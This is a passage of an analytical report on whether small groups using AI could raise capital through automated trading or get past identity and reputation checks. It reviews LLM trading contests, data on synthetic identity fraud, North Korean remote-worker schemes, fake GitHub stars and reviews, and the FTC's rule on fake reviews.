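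At 30% a year, $1 million takes about 26 years to become $1 billion. If it doubles every year, it takes about ten. But both figures assume that the group can trade hundreds of millions of dollars as cheaply as it traded the first million, when in fact large orders push the price against the trader. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, includes a common estimate of this effect, known as market impact, in the costs of simulated trades:

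cost per dollar traded = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Suppose that the group has $1 million, each order is 0.01% of a stock's daily volume, and the stock's daily volatility is 2%. Each trade then costs 0.02%, which comes to 1% a year if the group trades the whole sum 50 times. If it goes on trading the same stocks in the same way, its orders grow with the fund:

| Size of fund | Yearly cost of market impact | What is left of a 30% return | Yearly profit |
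|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% | 29% | $290,000 |
| $100 million | 10% | 20% | $20 million |
| $400 million | 20% | 10% | $40 million |
| $900 million | 30% | 0% | $0 |

This fund never reaches $1 billion. After 26 years it has about $267 million, and its yearly profit starts to fall once it passes $400 million. The group could raise the limit by trading less often or in more markets, but would then need more good ideas. Strategies that double money every year tend to depend on small markets, where the limit is lower. If market impact costs such a strategy 5% a year at $1 million, it stops making money at $400 million.

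Renaissance Technologies, a trading firm of about 300 people, earned an average of 66% a year before fees in its Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). The firm capped the fund at roughly $10 billion and paid out profits because it could not invest much more at the same return. A clinic chain needs far less than $10 billion, so the size limit matters less to its founders than whether AI can earn such returns at all.

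### Trials with real money

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six large language models (LLMs) $10,000 each for Alpha Arena, a 17-day contest in trading contracts that follow cryptocurrency prices. The models saw only market data and could take positions worth up to 20 times their stake. At that limit, a 5% price move against them would wipe out the stake. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four lost between 42% and 59%. By these figures, the six together lost about 30% of their money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account, puts the four models' losses at 31% to 63%.

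Luck played a large part. Blockworks reported that Grok 4 was up 31% after two and a half days, but by ForkLog's figures the model finished with less than half its starting money. Partway through the contest, two models had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading with similar borrowing and found that it did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

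Nof1 held another round from late November, in which eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks for about two weeks. Each model got $10,000 in each of four contests, for a total of $320,000. A Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the money and made a profit in only 6 of 32 cases. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining about 35% in the contest where it could see its rivals' results. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves". Nof1 raised $15 million from investors in May 2026, according to Sina.

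Other contests have had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of them and found that the median model made money in only two. In a six-week trial described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, returns ranged from a gain of almost 10% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. In July 2026, five agents traded about $1,000 each for a week. Cryptoast's *Trading crypto* reports that only Grok made a profit, of $3.69, and that Grok never changed its portfolio.

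The largest trial involved 3,505 accounts that users had funded with their own cryptocurrency. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Agents running a Qwen model traded 12 joke currencies for 21 days on a platform that the researchers' own laboratory operated. The median account lost about half its value, and 16% made a profit. The agents tended to copy one another, and 1,544 of them once bought the same token within an hour. But the platform charged 2.3% on every trade, so fees alone would halve an account after about 30 trades of its full balance.

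On the laboratory's second platform, where agents traded mostly simulated money at live prices from June to August 2026, the agents would have lost $148,000 by late July even without fees. In one week only 15% of them made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Their median position was five times the money behind it, whether the market was calm or volatile. Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 past situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, though one model cost about 25 times as much to run as another. A group may therefore gain little by renting a better model for this kind of short-term trading.

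### Skill, luck and hindsight

Researchers can repeat a test on past prices many times, but the model may have learned what happened next from its training data. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in parts of 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses correlated at 0.69 with the real moves. A test can also mislead by trading on news before it appears. A simple rule for trading on headlines earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when it could trade only after each headline appeared, because many headlines came out after the market had closed.

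Wang's benchmark releases each headline at the minute it was published and can hide company names. In 91 runs, six models traded large American stocks through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 or the rising market of 2026. Wang calculated each run's alpha, the return beyond what the same exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. No run had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

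The agents bought companies with good news but did just as well when they saw no headlines. In the 2020 crash, they cut their stock holdings from 69% of their money at the market's peak to 14% at its low, so they missed much of the recovery. A mechanical rule that followed price trends made more money than any of them in 2020 and 2026. None of the six models was among the strongest available, and a single run could have missed a small edge. But it would have shown an edge of 30% a year, which the founders would need to turn $1 million into $1 billion within 26 years.

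*When Agents Trade* (2025) reaches the more favourable conclusion that LLM agents can trade profitably in real time and often beat a buy-and-hold strategy. But its results vary widely. One agent lost 39% on Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 22% when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, warns that repeating a test doesn't correct for having chosen a favourable prompt, set of assets or period. Wang's study is the better guide for a group about to risk its savings, because it compares each decision with random choices on the same day. It found that the agents did no better than chance.

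### What established firms have

Moran thinks the same agents would do better inside a leading hedge fund, which has its own research and gets better prices when it trades. Large firms also rent space beside an exchange's computers so that their orders arrive sooner. A language model that takes several seconds to respond cannot compete on speed. It might be used for slower trades, but Wang found no measurable profit left in trading on a headline an hour after its publication.

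Large funds also have better access to credit. An ordinary American investor can usually borrow up to half the price of a share purchase, while a large fund can negotiate with its brokers to borrow more. Crypto exchanges lend far more freely to strangers, but Alpha Arena showed how quickly borrowing can ruin a trader.

Some large firms already trade in the small markets that a small group might prefer in order to avoid large funds. According to Forbes, the trading firm Susquehanna makes markets in sports bets, stakes money on elections and trades cryptocurrency. Established firms are also exploring language models, and Optiver has tested them on the exam it gives its interns. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, still thinks beginners sometimes notice things incumbents miss. He also expects anyone whose AI trading works to keep quiet about it, so public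 contests may understate what the best groups can do.

### The rules on automated trading

The main American control is the market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It requires a broker that connects customers to a stock exchange to check their orders first and block any that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. In 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

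Since 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and notify their regulator. People who trade only their own money through an ordinary broker are usually exempt, unless they use high-frequency methods or have a direct electronic connection to the market. A dozen founders can therefore let AI choose their trades, but their broker decides how much they may borrow and can close their account.

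Some crypto markets have no broker to make these checks. Traders connect a digital wallet directly to Hyperliquid, the exchange that hosted Alpha Arena's first round. The EU's main crypto law bans market manipulation but doesn't cover fully decentralized services with no intermediary. Among prediction markets, where people bet on events, Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange that checks its customers' identities, while Polymarket built its main market offshore and let people trade from crypto wallets. American regulators fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 and let it return to the US in 2025 through a licensed exchange it had bought. The SEC's market-access rule covers securities, so it generally applies to neither Kalshi nor Polymarket.

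Criminal law still covers these markets, but it can be hard to apply. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from the crypto platform Mango Markets by driving up the price of a token and borrowing against it. An American jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but a judge threw out the convictions the next year. Even a group that trades lawfully may have to pass an identity check to convert its profits into bank deposits.

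### Which groups could raise money this way

Trading could make capital a temporary bottleneck for a group that finds a real edge in a small market and needs only a few million dollars. At 30% a year, $1 million becomes $8 million in about eight years. But the group needs that first million. If it started with the $20,000 that Matthew Gallagher spent to start Medvi, it would take about 23 years to reach $8 million. Building a business can be faster, though it requires winning customers. The founders of Medvi and Base44 each made tens of millions of dollars within a year and a half.

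Capital will remain a limit for small groups in general, even with AI-run trading, because one trader can beat the market only if others fall short of it. As the economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991, all investors together earn the market's return before costs. Better AI may change which traders beat the market, but it can't let every small group do so at once.

A few groups will get rich by luck. If 100,000 groups each staked $10,000 on ten fair double-or-nothing bets in a row, about 98 would end up with more than $10 million, enough to fit out the forty clinics, and the others would lose everything. Heavily leveraged crypto contracts are close to these bets, but the exchange's fees make the odds worse.

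## Synthetic identity fraud as a test of identity checks

Founders who can't make their capital by trading may have to borrow it, and lenders will want to know who they are. AI can now produce convincing documents, faces and voices, so the first forecast implies that identity checks will become easier to fool. Synthetic identity fraud is one way to test whether this is happening. Fraudsters combine real and invented personal data to create a fictitious person, then typically borrow in that person's name and never repay.

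Synthetic identity fraud is large, and it was common before generative AI (AI that produces text, images and sound), so we can compare recent years with earlier ones. Lenders also lose their own money when a check fails, which gives them a reason to stop this fraud without waiting for a new law. By contrast, the firms that set up anonymous companies profited from asking few questions.

### What a lender checks

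American banks must verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. They generally collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, usually a Social Security number. *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes synthetic identity fraud, in which the identity belongs to no real person, from ordinary identity theft, in which a thief poses as a real person. A bank therefore has to establish both that the person named in the application exists and that the applicant is that person.

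Lenders also look at an applicant's credit history, which shows how a borrower has behaved but doesn't prove that the borrower is real. GAO says that a synthetic identity can go unnoticed for years.

### What each forecast predicts

Fraud per application or per dollar of credit is a better test than total losses, which can grow simply because people borrow more. Generative AI tools spread widely during 2023. If AI is weakening identity checks, the fraud rate should rise after that year and stay high. If banks and governments respond, as in the second forecast, it should rise and then fall back.

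The third forecast implies that the rate will hardly change, because lenders have AI too. Lenders that can't afford good tools should do worse than the rest. If lenders responded quickly, the outcome would look much like the second forecast.

TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026) illustrates the first forecast. The large American credit bureau says that one person with an AI agent can now do the work of a fraud ring that once needed ten people. TransUnion sells fraud detection and gives no measurements for this claim, but it is plausible. Still, the saved labor helps the fraudster only if lenders approve the applications.

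### Estimates from $182 million to $35 billion

Nobody knows how much this fraud costs. A lender may record the loss as a bad debt because an invented person never complains, whereas victims of ordinary identity theft eventually do. In 2021, American financial institutions sent the Treasury about 3,000 reports of suspected synthetic identity fraud, totaling $182 million, which GAO thinks is probably too low. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites an estimate of $35 billion for 2023 from FiVerity, an anti-fraud company. That is almost 200 times as much, a difference that two years' growth cannot explain.

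The trend is also uncertain. In 2022 the Boston Fed cited a study that put 2020 losses at $20 billion. But in the podcast *Synthetic identity fraud*, Mike Timoney, a vice president there who works on payment security, puts losses around 2020 at about $8 billion. Losses rose by 75% or more than quadrupled by 2023, depending on which starting figure you use.

A narrower estimate comes from the research firm Datos Insights, which worked with Mitek, a company that sells identity checks. Mitek's *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud* puts losses on unsecured credit in the United States, such as credit cards and personal loans, at $1.80 billion in 2020 and $2.94 billion in 2025, with $3.12 billion projected for 2026. It describes this as growth of roughly 16% a year, but the figures don't support that:

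(2.94 ÷ 1.80)^(1/5) − 1 = 10.3% a year

If losses had grown by 16%, they would have reached about $3.8 billion by 2025, and the projection for 2026 implies growth of only 6%. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* calls the 16% a "baseline increase", so it may describe something other than these losses. RegTech Analyst's *Why synthetic fraud is now a systemic risk for banks* says the study used survey data, which is another reason for caution because lenders often can't tell this fraud from ordinary default.

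Even if losses grew 10% a year, most of that growth could have come from growth in lending, so it doesn't show that checks are failing more often. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Americans owed about $820 billion on credit cards at the end of 2020 and about $1.28 trillion at the end of 2025. Datos's loss figures come to about $2.20 for every $1,000 of those balances in 2020 and $2.30 in 2025. The comparison is rough because the losses include personal loans and the balances don't. Card debt was also unusually low in 2020, which makes that year's loss rate look high and could hide a real increase.

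### The rise and fall at American lenders

TransUnion more regularly estimates how much credit synthetic identities can access through American car loans, bank credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. The last estimate comes from TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud*.

| End of 2021 | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
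| $2.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.4 billion |

Most of the rise came too early for generative AI to have caused it, although the rise and fall resembles the pattern in the second forecast. The amount grew by $0.7 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. The amount grew by $0.4 billion in 2023 and 2024 combined.

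The pandemic better explains the 2022 rise. Timoney says that fraudsters with synthetic identities moved from credit cards to emergency benefits and business loans in 2020 and 2021, because these were easier to get. When the programmes ended, the fraudsters looked for other targets. If many went back to lenders, the amount at risk would have risen in 2022 even without new technology.

The later fall is also less certain than it looks, because TransUnion measures potential losses with its own formula and sometimes revises the results. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) put potential losses at the end of 2024 at more than $3.3 billion, but TransUnion's 2026 report puts them at $3.1 billion. This revision is two-fifths as large as the fall during 2025.

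A more basic problem is that TransUnion can count only the synthetic identities it recognizes. If AI made them much harder to spot, the measured amount could fall while the real amount rose. Unpaid debts would eventually reveal some of these identities, but possibly not for years. This is the main reason not to treat the fall since 2024 as proof that the checks work.

### Fraud per application

SentiLink, which sells identity checks to lenders, publishes the share of account applications that it judges to be fraudulent. SentiLink (2025) reported that the share of applications judged to be synthetic fraud fell from 1% to 0.75% during the second half of 2024. That share averaged 0.58% in the second half of 2025, and SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) says it fell again in the first half of 2026.

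These rates are closer to what the test needs, and they show no lasting rise. SentiLink says only that the rate remains within the 0.5% to 0.9% range of all its earlier reports. A rate that stays in the same range while both sides get better tools roughly matches the third forecast. But the series starts in 2024, so it can't show what happened when generative AI first spread. The rates also count applications, not money, and SentiLink, like TransUnion, can miss good fakes.

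Ordinary identity theft, by contrast, has risen. SentiLink found that it went from 2% to almost 8% of applications for deposit accounts during the second half of 2024. Across all types of account, it averaged 5.61% in the second half of 2025, nearly ten times the synthetic rate. The average for the first half of 2026 was higher than in any earlier report, although the rate fell during those six months.

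Some fraudsters may have switched from inventing people to impersonating real ones. SentiLink's figures don't track individual fraudsters, so they can't confirm this. The switch would make sense, though, because checking that an applicant exists does little to stop someone who is using a real person's details. Depositors similarly moved their money to another tax haven when treaties came to cover theirs.

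### Where the fraud may have gone

Fraudsters can also move to other industries. TransUnion suggests that the fall at lenders may reflect a move to less prepared sectors, such as education, healthcare, government and telecommunications. Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026) supports this idea, reporting that 11% of the frauds LexisNexis Risk Solutions recorded worldwide in 2025 involved a synthetic identity, after an eightfold increase in a year.

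LexisNexis, which also sells fraud checks, draws on more than 100 billion online transactions, including banking, shopping and gambling. Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025* says synthetic identity theft rose strongly in Latin America, which LexisNexis links to the growth of regulated gambling there. An eightfold rise in one year could be partly due to changes in which companies report fraud or how they classify it. The 11% is also a share of fraud, not of transactions, so it would rise if other kinds of fraud declined.

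Even so, it is the strongest evidence here for the first forecast. New gambling sites may have less experience of this fraud than American card lenders, and may want to sign up customers quickly. The two sets of figures are compatible if AI gets more people past weak checks but not past those of more experienced lenders.

### The Social Security check

The most direct official response predates generative AI. In 2018 Congress told the Social Security Administration to let financial institutions check applicants' details against its records electronically. The service began in 2020 with a few pilot users and opened to all eligible institutions in 2022. With the applicant's consent, a bank submits a name, date of birth and Social Security number and learns whether all three match the records.

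A match doesn't prove that the applicant is the person in the records, so the service is aimed more at invented identities than at stolen ones. A failed match doesn't prove fraud, because a typing error or a name change can also cause one. GAO interviewed 16 companies that used the service or might have, and ten said the yes-or-no answer limited its value. The agency running the service was reluctant to give more detail, partly because that could help fraudsters.

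Cost also limited use of the service. By law, users' fees must cover its costs, but by September 2023 it had cost about $62 million and brought in about $25 million. After the agency raised fees that July, some users cancelled or bought fewer checks. Companies told GAO they saved the service for riskier customers, and one said other ways to validate applicants' details cost about half as much.

Officials told the auditors that their main goal was to recover the development costs, not to expand use of the service. The officials had no measure of whether it reduced fraud and no plans to open it to telecommunications companies, one of the sectors where TransUnion thinks the fraud may be moving. This suggests a weakness in the second forecast, since a government can build a sensible check and then give companies little reason to use it.

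The Social Security Administration has since changed course in response to the audit and to comments from users, according to its *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025). ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the agency would cut annual fees by about 25% and work on making failed matches more useful. SentiLink, which provides access to the service, calls it "very effective" but gives no figure. Neither the auditors nor the agency has shown how much fraud the service prevents.

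In the summer of 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology also revised its guidelines on digital identity. The new version tells services that check identities for federal agencies to run an anti-fraud programme and guard against AI-generated images and video. But private banks don't have to follow the guidelines, and TransUnion's figures had begun to fall before most organizations could have put the new version into practice.

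Some banks have taken simpler measures. Timoney says that many smaller banks still require new customers to come in, and that some banks have closed their online application pages after a surge of obvious fakes. His example is a bank whose applications jump from 300 a week to 3,000. Closing the page stops the fraud but also loses the bank honest customers who would have applied online. A large bank may be able to afford better software instead, as the third forecast would suggest.

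Timoney expects AI to increase fraud in general but isn't "overly concerned" that synthetic identities will get out of control. He says people who fight fraud tend to be a little behind and then catch up. The figures for American lenders are consistent with his view but too weak to prove it.

### North Korean remote workers

Someone who uses a false identity to get a job has to maintain it every day, while a loan applicant mainly has to pass a check at one moment. International sanctions largely shut North Korea out of normal trade, and it has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to earn money. Many have taken remote jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities. In 2024 a United Nations panel of experts estimated that these workers earned the country $250 million to $600 million a year.

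American court cases show how many employers missed the deception. Christina Chapman helped workers pose as Americans by keeping their company laptops at her home in Arizona. According to the Justice Department, the scheme reached 309 American businesses, used the stolen identities of 68 people and brought in more than $17 million. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Workers in the scheme also tried to get jobs at two government agencies, with little success.

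These cases can't show whether AI has made the problem worse, because they include only the workers investigators found, and nobody publishes the share of remote hires that are fraudulent. Chapman's scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, so most of it came before generative AI was widely available. Later evidence suggests that AI has made more people capable of this kind of fraud. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some North Korean workers relied on its Claude models to pass technical interviews and do the job, and seemed unable to write code or professional English without them.

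In such a case AI helps with the disguise and also supplies the skill. This supports the first forecast more directly than anything in the loan figures, because an employer's best protection against a fraudulent programmer used to be that the person had to do the work. Employers also had less reason than lenders to suspect a false identity, since they might never notice a loss if the work was good.

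However, the workers weren't an independent small group, because a state recruited them, gave them somewhere to work and moved the money. They also depended on people like Chapman, because a company would send a laptop to an American address but not to North Korea. Police could find the house and arrest its owner, much as prosecutors charged the people who ran anonymous payment services.

In January 2025 the FBI advised employers to do as much hiring and onboarding as possible in person. Some small banks use the same remedy. Meeting in person costs more than an online check, but better software doesn't give a fraudster someone to send to a branch.

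### What a false identity can buy

Even a successful synthetic identity usually brings in money only once. *SSA Slashes Identity Check Cost 40% To Increase Adoption*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud, puts the average loss at $15,000. At that rate, the group would need more than 500 invented borrowers to raise the $8 million for fitting out forty clinics, even with free labour. It would then have to run a visible business while hundreds of accounts with lenders went unpaid.

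A clinic chain must repeatedly show banks, landlords, insurers and health regulators who its owners are. A false identity that passes one check can still fail the next, and if it fails years later, the owners could lose everything they have built. If each yearly review had only a 10% chance of exposing a false owner, the chance of going undetected for ten years would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Synthetic identity fraud shows how well gatekeepers stop people who want to take money and disappear, which is much easier than running a clinic chain for ten years.

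Tighter identity checks may affect honest founders more than fraud does. The Boston Fed explains that AI can help recognize synthetic identities because they lack the long record that real people have, such as old email addresses, long credit histories and years of utility bills. A recent immigrant or a very young founder may lack that record too. Twelve such founders can go to a bank with their passports, which 500 invented people can't do, but they can't supply ten years of records.

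## Whether a track record can be manufactured

Identity is who someone is, and reputation is what others believe that person has done. A founder with a valid passport may have no reputation, while a freelancer who works under a pseudonym may have a good one with hundreds of customers.

The first forecast implies that AI will let newcomers manufacture a reputation cheaply. Agents would write reviews and endorsements, run accounts that follow the company, and invent a history of past work, so that a clinic chain founded last month could look as established as one that had been in business for twenty years. Medvi's invented doctors were a crude attempt at this. The benefit of more convincing fakes would depend on how customers and lenders respond once they know that anyone can fake a track record.

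### What fakes do to honest profiles

Suppose a website lists 1,000 honest clinics and 50 fake ones, all with equally good profiles. A patient who picks one at random gets an honest clinic about 95% of the time (1,000 out of 1,050). If AI makes faking so easy that there are 1,000 fakes, the figure drops to 50%. The honest clinics' profiles are then much weaker evidence, even though the clinics haven't changed. The fakers lose too, because a good profile no longer persuades many people.

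Patients would then look for something harder to copy, such as the age of a listing. Suppose 600 of the honest clinics have been listed for more than five years, while only 2% of fakers can get a listing that old.

| Chance that a good profile is honest | With 50 fakes | With 1,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| All clinics | 95% | 50% |
| Listed for more than five years | 99.8% | 97% |
| Listed for less than five years | 89% | 29% |

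The flood of fakes hardly affects the old clinics, but it turns an honest new clinic from a fairly safe choice into a poor one. Economists described this problem well before generative AI. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) showed that when people can easily start again under a new name, others have reason to distrust every newcomer until that newcomer has "paid dues".

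Other ways to show honesty also favour established firms. A clinic could offer each patient a $5,000 deposit that the patient keeps if the clinic cheats. A faker who hopes to take $2,000 from each patient would not offer it, but an honest group with 200 patients would have to tie up $1 million. Auditors can check a firm's accounts against its bank records, but a new firm has no past years to audit. A personal referral is free, but the founders need to know someone the customer already trusts.

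### Job applications after ChatGPT

AI suddenly made one signal that employers relied on easy to produce on the jobs website Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and send a written application with each bid. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score how closely applications for coding jobs matched the job descriptions. Before such models came into wide use, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who put effort into applications were also more likely to complete the job. After the models came into wide use, employers would pay much less for a tailored application, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

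Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers used instead, with data on 5.8 million bids from January to September 2023. In April, the website gave some paying members a tool that wrote a tailored application in one click. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer then fell by 52%. It fell even for applications written without the tool, so people who still did their own writing lost much of their advantage. The correlation between hearing back and a worker's reputation score, which the website bases on past reviews, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

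Reputation may also be a poor substitute for applications. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the application, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. In their simulation of a market where applications carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages during the five months after the tool appeared. Either the simulation overstates the damage or five months was too short for it to appear.

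### Fake stars on GitHub

A star on the software platform GitHub is closer to a reputation than an application is, since an application describes what someone promises to do. Users give stars to projects they like, and some investors treat the count as a sign that a young company's product is viable. Merchants sell fake stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched five and a half years of GitHub activity for two patterns: accounts that starred a single project and then went silent, and groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of one another. Accounts tend to star projects close together like this when a merchant has promised quick delivery. The paper found 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably bought them. Buying surged in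 2024. That July, about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars appeared to have run a fake star campaign.

Fake stars did little for projects that stayed online. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more real stars. After two months the association turned negative. Fake stars may drive people away, or weak projects may be more likely to buy them. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects reached GitHub's trending page, and most of the software packages linked to such projects had no other package depending on them.

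By January 2025, 90% of the projects and 57% of the accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with about 5% and 4% in random samples. Most of the missing projects were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, so GitHub may have removed many of them for being malware. About 84% of the projects had been active for less than ten days. That can be long enough to infect someone's computer, but it is of little use to a company that needs customers for years.

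These findings may not hold for AI agents. The search worked because merchants delivered stars quickly and in bulk, and most of the accounts did almost nothing else. An agent could spread its stars over a year while also writing code and answering questions. About 15% of the suspect accounts already had a more realistic mix of activity, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether they belonged to real people.

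### Fake reviews before and after AI

Businesses with little reputation have the most to gain from fake reviews. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurant reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains were less likely to have it, presumably because customers already knew them.

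Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), they found that buying reviews raised ratings and sales only briefly. Once sellers stopped, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for newer products. Customers drawn in by fake reviews may leave genuine negative ones if the product is bad.

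Reviewers in these groups bought the product so that Amazon would accept their reviews as genuine, and the sellers typically refunded them. AI could write such reviews for free, but sellers would still have to pay for the purchases. Website operators can also use AI to find fakes. Google reported that in 2024 it blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews that broke its rules, up from 170 million the year before. The increase could reflect more fakes, better detection or both, and the figures don't include fakes that Google missed.

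AI may make more difference to fake accounts that keep up a personality over time. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that imitate how people influence one another. They focus on politics, and they argue that the threat is emerging but don't measure it. The same technique could be used to promote a clinic, with a hundred fake patients who remember past conversations, disagree about small things and recommend the same doctor.

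*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of such swarms are emerging, but that wide use of fully autonomous ones remains unproven. It counts agents as a swarm only if they keep partly lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to what happens and pursue a goal with some independence. Fake accounts that people largely direct don't qualify, however much AI text they post.

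### The American rule on fake reviews

The second forecast is that governments will respond, and the United States adopted a rule against fake reviews in 2024. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a letter the Federal Trade Commission sent to companies, sets out the rule's terms. A business may not write, buy or sell a review that is attributed to someone who doesn't exist or never used the product, or that misrepresents the reviewer's experience of it. The rule also bans buying or selling fake followers, views and likes that could mislead people for a commercial purpose, if the buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake. The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation.

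The maximum penalty is high enough to deter fraud even if the chance of punishment is small. If a fake review earns a company $500, a 1% chance of the full penalty would cost it $531 on average. But a court may impose much less, and a company with no assets can't pay.

The rule took effect in October 2024, but by late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). That month it also sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. On the day it announced the letters, it cancelled a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, from offering any service that generates reviews. Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2025) reports that the FTC now thought its complaint against Rytr had no legal basis and its order unduly burdened AI innovation. The rule still applies to businesses that post invented reviews.

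In May 2026 the government brought a larger case against Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that allegedly posed as thousands of local repair firms and gave them invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star ones. According to the law firm Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*, the complaint alleges more than 15,000 fictitious Google profiles. The FTC says the company had operated under invented names since at least 2018. If so, one company manufactured local reputations in bulk for years before generative AI was available, and the government took about eight years to sue.

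In October the FTC sued Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail and allegedly took at least $60 million for services it often didn't provide. A court temporarily halted the company's activities (FTC 2026). Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) reports that the company allegedly paid rideshare drivers to write reviews and to photograph its paperwork in different places, so that it would seem to have worked there. AI can now generate such photographs, so they may soon be as weak as written reviews as evidence of past work.

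The FTC filed another suit that month, against the passport service GovAssist, but didn't use the new rule. The rule's provisions on fake reviews cover only those who write, create, buy or sell them, and the complaint didn't identify who had done so. The FTC relied instead on its general power to act against deception, because GovAssist had told visitors to its website that the reviews came from real customers. Companies could avoid the rule by leaving the faking to outsiders whom investigators can't connect to them.

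### Real records, earned quickly

A defender of the first forecast could accept all of this and still argue that small groups won't need fakes. Their agents could complete 2,000 small programming jobs well in a few months and collect 2,000 honest reviews. That record would not be synthetic, and it would satisfy the American rule, because real customers would have paid for the work and described what they received. It would become synthetic if the group's own agents posed as the customers, or if the founders claimed that experienced engineers had done the work.

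This argument is much better than the one about fakes, and it may already hold for work that customers can check immediately. But rivals can use the same agents to earn the same reviews, so buyers would soon want to know what else distinguishes the group. Buyers also learn little from a record of small jobs about how the group would handle a large one.

Many cases can replace years of experience when results appear quickly. If nothing goes wrong in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A clinic chain that takes blood from 3,000 patients without a serious injury can therefore show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, whether it took five years or one month. A lender can't build a record this quickly with three-year loans, because it has to wait for borrowers to repay or default. The estimate may also be wrong because the cases aren't independent.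 One recession can hurt all the borrowers at once, and copies of the same AI model can all make the same mistake.

A group that can't wait might buy an old company and inherit its accounts and customers, though a careful lender will ask who runs it now. Fraudsters can also open accounts today and have agents maintain them until they look old. A study by He et al. found that accounts that acted in groups to star projects often stayed active about as long as ordinary ones. Requiring an old account therefore delays fraudsters more than it stops them, and account age will be a weaker signal in five years if many of them start now.

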